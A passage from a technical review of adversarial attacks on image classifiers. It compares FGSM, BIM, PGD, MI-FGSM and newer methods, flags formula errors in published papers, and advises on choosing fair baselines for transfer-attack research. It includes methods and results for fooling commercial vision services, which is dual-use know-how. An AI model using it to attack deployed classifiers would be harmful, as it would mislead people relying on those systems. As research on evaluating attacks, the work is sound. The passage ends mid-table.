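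The same experiment shows why attacks keep the sign after the first step, although the derivation justifies it for one step only. When Yang and colleagues replaced the sign with the raw gradient, 59.1% of the values reached the edge, and the network's accuracy was 44.54%, compared with 43.19% with the sign. A version that accumulates raw gradients without clipping them, and clips only the image it feeds to the network, lowered accuracy to 42.88%. The sign is a good choice for repeated steps but not provably the best one, and the differences here are small.

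### BIM, I-FGSM and PGD

BIM and I-FGSM are two names for the same attack. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), a report on a software library of attacks, gives both names for the same formula, and Carlini and Wagner call it "iterative gradient sign". A comparison that listed BIM and I-FGSM as separate baselines would include the same attack twice, possibly with different step sizes.

PGD, short for projected gradient descent, uses the same update but starts from a random point within the budget:

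x′₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn uniformly between −ε and ε

Yang and colleagues treat PGD's random start as its only difference from BIM. Tao and colleagues add that PGD's step size can be chosen freely, whereas they define I-FGSM with α = ε/T. Under their definition, I-FGSM therefore does not need the clipping that PGD requires.

Adding a random start while keeping α = ε/T makes the final perturbation smaller. With a budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6, a value that starts at −10 ends at 6 even if its gradient is always positive. Averaged over all starting points, a value whose gradient never changes sign ends at 12 instead of 16. The steps must add up to at least twice the budget to guarantee that such a value reaches the edge from any start.

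*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents PGD as the "ultimate" first-order adversary, meaning the strongest attack that uses only gradients. That claim applies when the attacker has the target model's gradients. For transfer attacks, Li and colleagues found that PGD performed about as well as I-FGSM, and slightly worse in most cases, so PGD's reputation is no reason to expect it to be a stronger baseline than I-FGSM.

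You can't identify the attack a library function runs from its name alone. Kim's library makes the random start optional, and the main PGD example in the report turns it off, so that example runs BIM. FGSM also has variants with a random start. One of them, R+FGSM, first moves every value by α in a random direction and then takes a sign step of ε − α. With a budget of 8 and α = 4, its one-step form moves a value by 8 if the two directions agree and by 0 if they don't, so it isn't a suitable substitute for plain FGSM.

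### When the printed formula is a different attack

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, choose I-FGSM as the baseline for judging other transfer attacks. They print its update as

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵢ, y))

where L is the loss and θ the model's weights. The step is ε, and there is no clipping. They describe ε as controlling the perturbation's magnitude, and earlier in the paper they use the same letter for the small perturbation magnitude that defines the attack. A reader would reasonably set it to 16.

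Ten such steps can move a value by 160 levels, ten times the budget, or by 128 if one step goes the opposite way. Jin and colleagues also let the attack stop as soon as it causes a misclassification, which the original BIM does not do. If FGSM fools the surrogate on an image, the procedure as printed stops after one step and returns the FGSM image. On other images it continues and can far exceed the budget.

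If ε is only the step size, setting it to 1.6 for ten steps corrects the perturbation size. Jin and colleagues do call ε the step size when they describe another attack. Early stopping would still be a problem because it tends to leave the image just past the surrogate's decision boundary, where the L-BFGS attack also stops and where transfer is poor.

The same paper describes MI-FGSM with a separate α that depends on the budget and the number of steps. Anyone who implemented both attacks as printed could therefore be comparing a baseline that changes pixel values by up to 160 levels with a newer attack that changes them by at most 16. The paper reports no success rates, so the baseline formula did not distort any scores published in it. Checking the accompanying code would be a safer way to reproduce the baseline than relying on the formula.

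*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, and *One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024) contain a milder version of this error. They also print BIM with ε as the step size, but they keep the clipping. The first step is then a full FGSM step, and each later step either leaves a value at the edge of the budget or moves it by the whole budget. The perturbation stays within the budget, but the attack can't make the fine adjustments that small steps are meant to allow.

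Carlini and Wagner's formula for BIM clips each step separately, although their text says that the attack clips the accumulated result. Clipping a step of 1 to a budget of 8 has no effect, so 100 such steps could change a pixel value by 100. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) omits the sign function from its FGSM formula, so the step follows the raw gradient and has no fixed size.

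A quick check catches most of these errors. After running the attack, the researcher computes the largest change to any value in each image. If it exceeds the budget, the clipping is missing or misplaced. For FGSM, nearly all values should have changed by exactly ε.

### The momentum update

MI-FGSM replaces BIM's current gradient with a running sum. Dong and colleagues start from g₀ = 0 and x′₀ = x, and at each step compute

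gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y)‖₁, x′ₜ₊₁ = Clip( x′ₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The scale of the gradient varies from step to step, and dividing by the norm stops an unusually large gradient from dominating the accumulated gradient. The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 the attack is BIM. Dong and colleagues use μ = 1, which counts every past gradient equally. They omit the clipping because they set α = ε/T, while Wang and colleagues include it.

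Momentum can change how far repeated steps move a value. Suppose the normalised gradient entries for one value alternate between +3 and −2, in some small unit. BIM uses only the sign of the current entry, so after ten steps of 1.6 the value is back where it started. MI-FGSM uses the sign of the running sum, which goes 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 and so on and never turns negative, so every step is upwards and the value moves by the full 16.

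Dong and colleagues found that successive perturbations point in more similar directions under MI-FGSM than under BIM. Their main explanation for the benefit is that the steadier direction helps the attack escape regions that fool only the surrogate. But they also note that steadier steps produce a larger L2 norm, which may itself help transfer. Some of MI-FGSM's gain over BIM could therefore come from using more of the same L∞ budget. A researcher can test this by reporting the L2 norms of both attacks, or by comparing the attacks at equal L2 norm.

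## What the baseline scores show about transfer

BIM usually fools the surrogate model much more often than FGSM does, but its examples transfer less well to victim models. Researchers have known this since 2016 and still disagree about the cause. BIM may overfit the surrogate, FGSM may benefit from its larger perturbation, or the usual BIM settings may be poor. The cause matters when choosing a baseline because, if the settings are at fault, better ones could make BIM much harder to beat.

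### What each score measures

FGSM uses one gradient, computed at the original image, so its score depends on how well that gradient predicts the victim's loss. Let g be the surrogate's gradient and h the victim's at the same image. An FGSM step made on the surrogate raises the victim's loss by roughly

ε · Σᵢ hᵢ · sign(gᵢ) = ε · (2a − 1) · Σᵢ |hᵢ|

where a is the share of Σᵢ |hᵢ| that falls on pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign. If a = 1, the step works as well as FGSM run on the victim itself. If a = 0.5, agreements and disagreements cancel.

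Slight agreement between the signs of two networks' gradients can be enough for an attack to transfer. At a = 0.52, the transferred step achieves only 4% of the loss increase available to an attacker who has the victim's gradient. But for an image with 150,528 values and normally distributed gradient entries, that 4% is about twelve times the change that random signs would typically produce, ε·√(Σᵢ hᵢ²). This helps to explain how FGSM can transfer between networks whose gradients are almost orthogonal, as they were in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The formula is a linear approximation, so the score also depends on how well it holds over a full step of 16/255.

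After its first step, BIM computes gradients at images it has already altered to raise the surrogate's loss. The final images are closely tailored to the surrogate, and the transfer score measures how often they also fool the victim.

The L-BFGS attack stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so the image usually fools the victim only if the victim's boundary is at least as close in that direction. In the earlier two-pixel example, the victim's boundary was about 1.9 times as far away as the surrogate's, so the attack failed on the victim even though the two models had similar gradients. The same pair of models can therefore have a low L-BFGS score and a high FGSM score.

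### How researchers found the ranking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) is mainly about training ImageNet models on adversarial images, but it also measures transfer between four networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and an Inception v4. For each surrogate and attack, the paper tests 1,000 altered images on the other three networks, with a budget of 16 brightness levels per pixel. BIM takes 20 steps of one level each.

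They also ran an iterative attack towards the surrogate's least probable label. The table gives averages over the twelve surrogate-victim pairs. A top-1 error means the victim's most probable label is wrong, and a top-5 error means the true label is not among its five most probable.

| Victim's error | Images counted | FGSM | BIM | Iterative, least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | Only those that fooled the surrogate | 54% | 39% | 12% |
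| Top-1 | All | 51% | 46% | 31% |
| Top-5 | Only those that fooled the surrogate | 44% | 14% | 6% |
| Top-5 | All | 26% | 17% | 11% |

FGSM came first on all twelve pairs by every one of these measures, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which images are counted. It leads BIM by 15 points in the first row and by 5 in the second. FGSM fooled the surrogate less often than BIM did (66% top-1 error against 76%), so the filter removes more of its failures, and the images that remain are probably easier to attack. The second row is closer to the attack success rate defined earlier, although it includes images that the networks get wrong without any attack.

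The least-likely-label attack caused an error of at least 99% on its surrogate and transferred worst. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that attacks that are stronger on the surrogate might transfer less well, possibly because iterative attacks overfit. They did not test this, but they still recommend single-step attacks in the paper's abstract as the best choice for attacking an unseen model.

A year later, Dong and colleagues ran FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM on four ordinary ImageNet networks: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. They used a budget of 16, ten steps for the two iterative attacks, and 1,000 images that every tested model classified correctly. The victims also included three networks trained on adversarial images made with other models, which is a defence against transfer. Averaging over the four surrogates gives these success rates:

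| Tested on | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate | 65.4% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| The other three ordinary networks | 28.6% | 24.2% | 52.4% |
| The three defended networks | 10.6% | 7.0% | 17.0% |

FGSM beat BIM on 22 of the 24 pairs of surrogate and victim. Both exceptions had Inception v3 as the victim. In one, with Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, BIM fooled Inception v3 on 37.8% of images and FGSM on 32.6%. MI-FGSM beat both attacks on every pair and matched BIM on the surrogate, so it could replace FGSM as the strongest baseline on victims.

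### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues report more recent figures for a wider range of victims but only one surrogate, ResNet-50. They used an ImageNet-compatible set of 1,000 images, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and a budget of 16/255. The iterative attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255. Seven victims are ordinary networks, of which three are convolutional, like the surrogate, and four are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The other five victims use defences. AT trains the network on adversarial images, and RS (randomised smoothing) classifies noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. HGD, NRP and DiffPure try to remove the perturbation before classification.

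| Tested on | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% | 22.5% |
| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% | 26.2% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% | 28.1% |
| AT | 40.0% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| HGD | 8.8% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
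| RS | 26.8% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| NRP | 53.1% | 42.3% | 58.5% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 8.7% | 13.3% |
| **Average, all thirteen** | 30.3% | 27.7% | 38.3% |
| **Average without the surrogate** | 28.7% | 21.7% | 33.1% |

Wang and colleagues report the first of the two averages, which includes the surrogate. BIM succeeds about twice as often as FGSM on the surrogate, so including it obscures much of the difference in how well the two attacks transfer. Without the surrogate, FGSM's lead over BIM grows from 2.6 to 7.0 points, and MI-FGSM's lead over FGSM falls from 8.0 to 4.5. The second average is therefore the better one to cite as evidence about transfer.

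The scores for individual victims are more informative than either average. FGSM beats BIM on all twelve victims, by 0.3 points on AT to 18.1 on VGG-16. On AT and RS, all three attacks score within about a point of each other, so those two victims are of little use for comparing them, and some of their errors may be ones they also make on clean images. MI-FGSM beats FGSM on every victim except DiffPure, where it trails by 2.5 points.

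FGSM fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled the surrogate model used to create the perturbations. A perturbation can fail on the surrogate and still fool another model, so an attack's success rate on the surrogate does not limit its success rate on other models.

The benefit of momentum varies greatly between the two studies. On ordinary victims, MI-FGSM beat FGSM by 24 points in Dong and colleagues' experiments and by 6 in the 2026 benchmark. Both used the same budget and number of steps, but they tested different networks and the newer study has only one surrogate, so the published figures can't show which difference is responsible. A gain over FGSM on one set of networks is therefore a poor predictor of the gain on another.

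### Does BIM overfit the surrogate?

Overfitting is the usual explanation for BIM's poor transfer. Dong and colleagues argue that FGSM "underfits" because its linear approximation fails over a large step, while BIM greedily follows the surrogate's gradient into local peaks of the loss that other models don't share. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) gives the same explanation and uses it to justify randomly transforming the image during the attack. The explanation is plausible and fits Liu and colleagues' discovery of small regions that fool only one network. But the gap between the surrogate's score and the victim's can't be used to test the explanation, because it is the result being explained.

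Dong and colleagues ran BIM on Inception v3 with one to ten steps and found that its success on victim models gradually fell as the number of steps rose. They took this as proof of overfitting. Under their rule α = ε/T, however, one step is FGSM, and ten steps usually produce a smaller perturbation than one. Adding steps therefore makes the perturbation both smaller and better fitted to the surrogate, and either change could reduce transfer.

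Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, held BIM's step size fixed and added steps, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. Transfer rose and then levelled off, and with enough steps BIM overtook FGSM. If fitting the surrogate for longer harmed transfer, the rate should have fallen. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual BIM transfers badly because it takes too few steps.

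Comparing their BIM scores with those in the 2026 benchmark shows the scale of the effect. All four attacks below used a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images.

| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (Wang and colleagues) | 54.6% | 48.2% | 32.8% |
| BIM, 10 steps of 1.6 (Wang and colleagues) | 36.5% | 33.6% | 17.7% |
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps of 1.6 (Wang and colleagues) | 57.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% |
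| BIM, 20 steps of 4 (Zhang and colleagues) | 76.4% | 77.3% | 34.8% |

This comparison is not controlled. Zhang and colleagues used a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, and the trained weights and image preparation may also differ, so I would not attribute the exact differences in score to the settings. Still, plain BIM with more and larger steps scores about twice as high as the standard version on all three victims, and well above the benchmark's MI-FGSM on two of them. A new attack that beats only the ten-step BIM could easily score lower than BIM with different settings.

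In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also tested the supposed conflict between strength and transfer. They ran BIM with three losses and recorded where each model ranked the true class among the 1,000 labels. A rank of 1 means the model is still right, and a larger number means the attack pushed the true class further down.

| Loss | True class's rank on ResNet-50 (surrogate) | True class's rank on VGG-16 | Success rate on VGG-16 |
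|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's margin | 390 | 19 | 74.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 41 | 76.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues' relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 81 | 78.5% |

Attacks that were stronger on the surrogate were also stronger on the victim, whereas Kurakin and colleagues suggested an inverse relationship. The true class's rank shows this more clearly than the success rate does. On DenseNet-121, another victim, all three losses had success rates between 75% and 77%, but the rank rose from 15 to 72.

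Overfitting to a single surrogate probably does matter, though, in a sense that has little to do with the number of steps. Dong and colleagues attacked three of their four ordinary networks at once, by averaging the networks' raw scores, and tested on the fourth. The images, budget and ten steps were the same as before. Averaged over the four held-out networks, the success rates changed as follows:

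| Crafted on | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 28.6% | 24.2% | 52.4% |
| Three networks together | 40.1% | 57.8% | 78.8% |

FGSM gained 12 points and BIM gained 34, which put BIM clearly ahead on every held-out network. The overfitting account predicts this, because an attack that fits its surrogate closely should benefit most from a set of surrogates whose only common features are those they share with other models. FGSM fits its surrogate loosely, so it has less to gain. BIM also beat FGSM on all three defended networks when the researchers attacked the six other models together, though by only 3 to 4 points and with 20 steps.

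The averaged gradient may change sign less often, which would make BIM's perturbation larger and explain part of its gain. A larger perturbation can't explain why BIM with the averaged gradient beats FGSM, because FGSM's perturbation is already about as large as the budget allows.

The usual ranking also fails for targeted attacks. With six surrogates and a much larger budget of 48, FGSM produced the chosen label on at most 0.5% of images for each of the four ordinary held-out networks, while BIM reached 3.3–9.0% and MI-FGSM 11.4–17.6%. FGSM did no better on the surrogates, so beating it in a targeted comparison is almost meaningless.

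### How much of FGSM's lead comes from size?

Zhang and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the L2 norm of BIM's perturbations and how well they transfer, across different step sizes and numbers of steps. Size can't be the only factor, as they also point out. With enough steps, BIM transfers better than FGSM under the same L∞ budget, even though FGSM's perturbations have nearly the largest L2 norm that budget permits.

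A correlation across settings doesn't show how much of FGSM's lead over the usual BIM comes from perturbation size, because extra steps both increase the norm and fit the perturbation more closely to the surrogate. To isolate the effect of size, the researcher has to compare the attacks at the same norm.

In an appendix, Dong and colleagues repeated their experiments under an L2 budget with the fast gradient method and an iterative version of it. On ordinary victim models, the two methods tied at about 42%, and each won on six of the twelve pairs, whereas FGSM had led by 4 points under the L∞ budget. On the defended networks, the single-step method still led by 33% to 22%.

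But two attacks with the same L2 budget can produce perturbations with different L2 norms. The single-step attack uses the whole budget. The iterative version takes ten steps, each a tenth as long, so it uses the whole budget only if all ten point in the same direction. Its perturbations were probably smaller here too. The experiment also replaces the sign step with a step along the gradient, so it changes more than how perturbation size is measured. For both reasons, it is weak evidence in either direction.

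Liu and colleagues' comparison is a better test because they measured each attack's distortion. At equal distortion, their Adam attack transferred slightly better than FGSM, even though it fooled its surrogate on every image. Fitting the surrogate closely therefore doesn't necessarily reduce transfer when the perturbations are equally large. The comparison was small and used Adam instead of BIM, so we can't tell from it how much of BIM's weaker transfer is due to the size of its perturbations.

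Testing whether FGSM's lead comes from the direction of its changes or from their size would take little compute. The researcher runs BIM at the full budget, measures the root-mean-square change for each image, and then runs FGSM on the same image with that value as its step. If BIM's changes average 13.0 levels, as in the earlier worked example, FGSM gets a step of 13.0 instead of 16. Both attacks then stay within the L∞ budget and have nearly the same L2 norm. The lead came from size if it disappears under these conditions, and FGSM's direction transfers better if it remains.

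On current evidence, I think the usual ten-step setting explains much of FGSM's lead over BIM. It leaves BIM with a smaller perturbation and no steps left to correct early mistakes, and BIM overtakes FGSM when it gets more steps. Relying on a single surrogate also limits BIM, since adding surrogates helps it far more than it helps FGSM. The evidence is weakest for the claim that BIM gets worse simply because it iterates for longer.

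### Commercial vision services

All the victims so far are research models trained on ImageNet or similar data. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested older attacks on four commercial services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. Unusually, it included the L-BFGS attack, under the name BLB.

For the object task, the researchers took 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They trained surrogates on only about 500 images per class, sometimes starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. These surrogates represent a less informed attacker than most benchmarks assume. The researchers varied the surrogate's architecture, depth and training, and combined each version with nine attacks, which gave 180 settings and 36,000 altered images. They repeated the experiment with 200 photographs of faces and the services' gender classifiers,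 leaving out Google, which did not offer one.

Scoring was harder than on ImageNet because a service may return "sports" and "sphere" for a baseball, each with its own confidence, and neither is really a mistake. Mao and colleagues built a list of acceptable labels for each class and service by hand, using the services' responses to the original photographs. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and AWS and below 10% for the other two services. An altered image counted as misclassified if no acceptable label remained. It counted as matched if the service returned a label equivalent to the surrogate's wrong label. An image could be matched without being misclassified, because a service can return both an acceptable label and one that matches the surrogate's error.

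They then fitted a linear regression to the ResNet surrogates' results to estimate each attack's effect with the service and the surrogate's training held fixed. The effects are in percentage points relative to a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image. Their standard errors are about half a point.

| Attack | Effect on misclassification | Effect on matching |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | +7.8 | −1.0 |
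| FGSM | +7.3 | +2.1 |
| PGD | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| Iterative, least likely label | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| R+FGSM | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | −4.7 | −2.6 |
| L-BFGS | −4.8 | −2.5 |
| DeepFool | −5.0 | +1.5 |

FGSM's misclassification rate is 7 points higher than that of PGD, a close relative of BIM, and 12 points higher than that of L-BFGS. These gaps are large given that the average misclassification rate over all settings ranged from 6% on Aliyun to 23% on Google. According to the study's slides, FGSM achieved the best transfer rates, but in the regression it is level with the other single-step attack for misclassification and with PGD and R+FGSM for matching. On the gender task, FGSM came first in both directions, raising the rate by 9.2 points for women and 7.0 for men, compared with 5.6 and 4.7 for PGD.

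Mao and colleagues suggest that the gradient at the original image is probably the most transferable information an attacker has. That would explain why single-step attacks do well, but perturbation size explains the misclassification results at least as well. The three attacks with the lowest misclassification scores all search for a small perturbation. The study found a correlation of 0.8 between a perturbation's L2 norm and misclassification, and almost none with its L∞ norm after removing the overlap between the two norms. It also found that perturbations with a large L2 norm can transfer well without using any gradient. Because FGSM's perturbation is large and L-BFGS's is small, the 12-point gap between them is weak evidence of which attack finds the better direction.

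In many cases, raising κ, the confidence parameter in Carlini and Wagner's attack, did not increase misclassification by the services. This complicates the earlier advice to strengthen optimisation-based attacks by raising κ. Transfer correlated with the gap between the surrogate's two highest softmax probabilities, rather than the gap between its raw scores. A researcher who uses a high-κ baseline should check that the higher setting improves transfer on the models being tested.

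The ranking may not hold for other classes or for current versions of the services. The object task covers only ten classes, and the success criterion depends on lists the researchers compiled by hand. They warn against using the results to compare the companies. The regression also assumes that each attack has the same effect on every service, so a figure such as FGSM's 7.3 points averages over four quite different systems and does not predict the effect on any one of them.

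## Choosing baselines to match the claim

Papers on transfer attacks make different kinds of claim, so no single baseline suits them all. A new optimiser replaces BIM's update rule, a new image transformation is added to an existing optimiser, and a new way of training surrogates does not change the attack. The baseline should be whatever a well-informed attacker would have used without the new method. In the table, "back-end" means the basic optimiser to which a researcher adds a new idea.

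| Claim | Baselines to run |
|---|---|
| A new one-step attack transfers better | FGSM |
| A new optimiser transfers better | BIM, MI-FGSM and the best recent optimiser |
| A new input transformation transfers better | The back-end with no transformation, and earlier transformations on the same back-end |
| A new loss transfers better | A strong back-end with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the same back-end with earlier losses |
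| A new way of training surrogates helps | A strong back-end on the ordinary surrogate, and on surrogates trained in earlier ways |
| A new targeted attack transfers better | Other targeted attacks, run for long enough (often about 300 steps) |
| A new attack needs a smaller perturbation | L-BFGS or a successor such as Carlini and Wagner's attack, at several perturbation sizes |

Comparing a new optimiser with BIM shows what its update rule adds to plain sign steps, comparing it with MI-FGSM shows whether it beats simple momentum, and comparing it with the best recent optimiser shows whether anyone should switch to it. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the highest-scoring optimiser is MEF, which averages 77.5% against 38.3% for MI-FGSM. But MEF samples gradients at several points around the image for each step. A new optimiser that computes only one gradient per step could score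 below MEF and still be useful, so it also needs a baseline that computes only one. One candidate is NI-FGSM, which moves a little way along the accumulated gradient before computing the next gradient, and averages 40.0%.

Ambiguous abbreviations can lead to the wrong baseline. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, PI-FGSM is a "patch-wise" attack that spreads any excess perturbation over neighbouring pixels. Li and colleagues use the same name for a different algorithm, which looks ahead along the previous step's gradient. If a paper lists only "PI-FGSM", readers can't tell which attack it means.

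### "A+B against B"

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, object to a common way of presenting a new attack A. Instead of comparing A with an older attack B, the paper adds A to B and compares the combination with B alone. This shows whether A adds anything to B. It can't show that A is better than B, as some invented success rates make clear:

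| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 30% | 50% |
| With A | 40% | 55% |

If A+B beats B by five points but A alone is ten points worse than B, someone who can use only one of them should choose B. The five-point gain may not be impressive either, because another old attack, C, might have added eight points to B. A paper that claims both that A is better than B and that the two work well together needs all four cells of the table. To claim that A is the best thing to add to B, it also needs results for B+C.

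Zhao and colleagues use the example of Admix, which mixes a little of another image into the input before computing each gradient. Its original paper compared Admix plus SIM with SIM alone. SIM is an older transformation that computes gradients on copies of the image with scaled pixel values. Zhao and colleagues ran each attack separately, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and the same number of input copies, which are transformed versions of the image whose gradients the attack averages at each step. They also ran DIM, the oldest transformation in their study, which randomly resizes and pads the image.

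| Victim | PGD, no transformation | Admix | SIM | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 86.7% | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| VGG-19 | 72.7% | 83.5% | 85.6% | 99.1% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 53.4% | 61.8% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 21.2% | 26.5% | 29.5% | 36.9% |

Admix does improve on the plain attack, but it loses to SIM on all four victims and loses to DIM by more. (ViT misclassifies 5.3% of the unaltered images, so its row slightly overstates every attack.)

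Wang and colleagues' benchmark has the opposite order, with Admix at 56.6% and SIM at 47.9%. The two studies most likely ran different methods under the name Admix. Li and colleagues note that Admix includes SIM's scaling by default. If Wang and colleagues kept that default, their 8.7-point gap again compares Admix's mixing plus SIM with SIM alone, and doesn't conflict with the table above.

### How often papers compare similar attacks

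Zhao and colleagues also checked how the original papers tested 23 well-known attacks published between 2018 and 2022. They sorted the attacks into five categories by main idea and recorded whether each paper compared its attack directly with another from the same category. By a count of their table, 10 of the 23 did.

That count is a little harsh, since the earliest attack in each category had no listed predecessor to face. Leaving out those five gives 10 of 18, and the categories differ greatly:

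| Category | What the attacks change | Later attacks compared directly with one of their own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient stabilisation | The optimiser, usually through momentum | 2 of 2 |
| Input augmentation | The image, before each gradient | 0 of 4 |
| Feature disruption | The loss, which acts on intermediate layers | 2 of 4 |
| Surrogate refinement | The surrogate's training or structure | 2 of 4 |
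| Generative modelling | The whole method: a trained network produces the perturbation | 4 of 4 |

None of the four input transformations that followed DIM (TIM, SIM, VT and Admix) had been directly compared with another transformation. When Zhao and colleagues ran them with equal numbers of copies, all four did worse than DIM on four victim models. Eight of the 23 attacks in the study had not been directly compared with any of the others.

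The survey records only whether a direct comparison exists, so some of the ten may have used unequal settings. Its sample is also too small and too old to show how common such comparisons are in current papers.

Comparing a new attack only with attacks from other categories can make it look better than it is. Wang and colleagues observe that transformations often beat optimisers, yet several papers tested a new transformation against optimisers. In their benchmark, a transformation called LPM averages 39.7%, which beats the optimiser MI-FGSM but is below the 49.6% average of DIM, an older transformation.

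### Later attacks that score below earlier ones

Wang and colleagues list 21 optimisers after VMI-FGSM, and 10 of them have a lower average success rate than VMI-FGSM. They also list 18 transformations after DIM, and 5 of those have a lower average than DIM. The table compares four of these later attacks with the older attacks they should have beaten. The last column excludes the surrogate model.

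| Attack | Type | Published average | Average over victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Optimiser | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Optimiser | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | Optimiser | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | Optimiser | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| AI-FGTM (later) | Optimiser | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| AdaMSI-FGM (later) | Optimiser | 39.9% | 34.9% |
| DIM | Transformation | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| ATTA (later) | Transformation | 40.2% | 35.3% |
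| LPM (later) | Transformation | 39.7% | 34.8% |

AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM both adapt the step size during the attack. They beat BIM by 9 and 13 points on the victim models but lose to VMI-FGSM by 18 and 14. However, VMI-FGSM needs a lot of computation. At each step it corrects the gradient using the average gradient at randomly chosen nearby images. By Li and colleagues' count, this correction takes 20 gradient computations per step, while AI-FGTM's published formula uses one.

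MI-FGSM is a fairer baseline for AI-FGTM because both attacks use one gradient per step, and AI-FGTM still trails this simpler attack by two points. On this evidence, AdaMSI-FGM improves on MI-FGSM by only about two points, a gain that the earlier NI-FGSM had already achieved.

For transformations, the first thing to check is the back-end, the attack to which each one is added. Wang and colleagues add each transformation to MI-FGSM unless it changes the optimiser, so MI-FGSM's 33.1% is the result without any transformation. DIM adds 12.4 points to that. ATTA, which trains a network to imitate the transformations that best remove the perturbation, adds 2.1 points. LPM, which masks regions of the image that matter mainly to the surrogate, adds 1.6. A researcher who compared ATTA on MI-FGSM with plain BIM would report a gain of nearly 14 points, most of it due to momentum.

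These scores don't prove that the original papers reported wrong numbers, because the benchmark uses one surrogate for these attacks, and an attack may do better on another or with different settings. An attack with a low average can also do well against particular defences. TIM, which makes the perturbation work on shifted copies of the image, averages only 38.8%, but it fools the DiffPure defence on 32.3% of images, compared with 19.9% for DIM. It also beats DIM on randomised smoothing (32.5% against 28.8%). If a paper claims to beat certain defences, its baseline has to be the older attack that does best against them.

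### What happens on a stronger back-end

Many papers add a new idea to BIM or MI-FGSM and report the improvement. Li and colleagues suspected that ordinary transformations could produce the same improvement, so they built a benchmark, TA-Bench, to test this. They first searched for a strong back-end.

The search used either a plain or a random start, and either no momentum or one of three kinds. It also switched each of six augmentations on or off: DIM, TIM, SIM, Admix, uniform noise, and randomly dropping patches of the perturbation. Because Admix always included SIM, these choices give 384 combinations. Li and colleagues crafted images on each of ten surrogates and tested them on the other nine models, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and one augmented copy per step.

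An attack's score is the victims' remaining accuracy, averaged over all surrogates, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The winning attack combined noise, patch dropping, DIM, TIM and the look-ahead version of PI-FGSM, and left the victims with 42.42% accuracy, a success rate of 57.6%. Plain BIM left them with 91.58% accuracy, a success rate of 8.4%.

The same augmentations with NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM gave victim accuracies of 42.45% and 42.46%, gaps too small to matter, so a researcher could use any of the three as the back-end. Adding more augmentations usually strengthened the attack, but adding SIM to the best combination raised the victims' accuracy to 43.12%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.11%. Li and colleagues suggest that scaling or mixing on top of patch dropping distorts the image too much. They used default settings throughout the search, so a tuned combination might do better.

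They then took published losses and ran each on both back-ends. All four losses in the next table act on the surrogate's intermediate layers. The table gives success rates averaged over the ten surrogates, and the gain over the same back-end without the new loss.

| Loss | On BIM | Gain | On the strong back-end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 8.4% | – | 57.6% | – |
| NAA | 27.4% | +18.9 | 57.4% | −0.2 |
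| ILA++ | 20.2% | +11.7 | 58.5% | +0.9 |
| FIA | 19.9% | +11.5 | 45.9% | −11.7 |
| TAP | 8.8% | +0.3 | 48.5% | −9.1 |

NAA more than triples BIM's success rate but doesn't improve the strong back-end, and FIA makes that back-end clearly worse. Li and colleagues tuned each method's settings on 500 separate images, so poor tuning of the newer methods probably doesn't explain these results.

A weak back-end can also make a good idea look ineffective. SE and PNA are designed for vision transformers. SE attaches a classifier after each block and attacks all of these classifiers, and PNA ignores the gradient that flows through the attention layers. LinBP computes gradients as if certain nonlinear layers were linear.

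| Method | Surrogate | Gain on BIM | Gain on the strong back-end |
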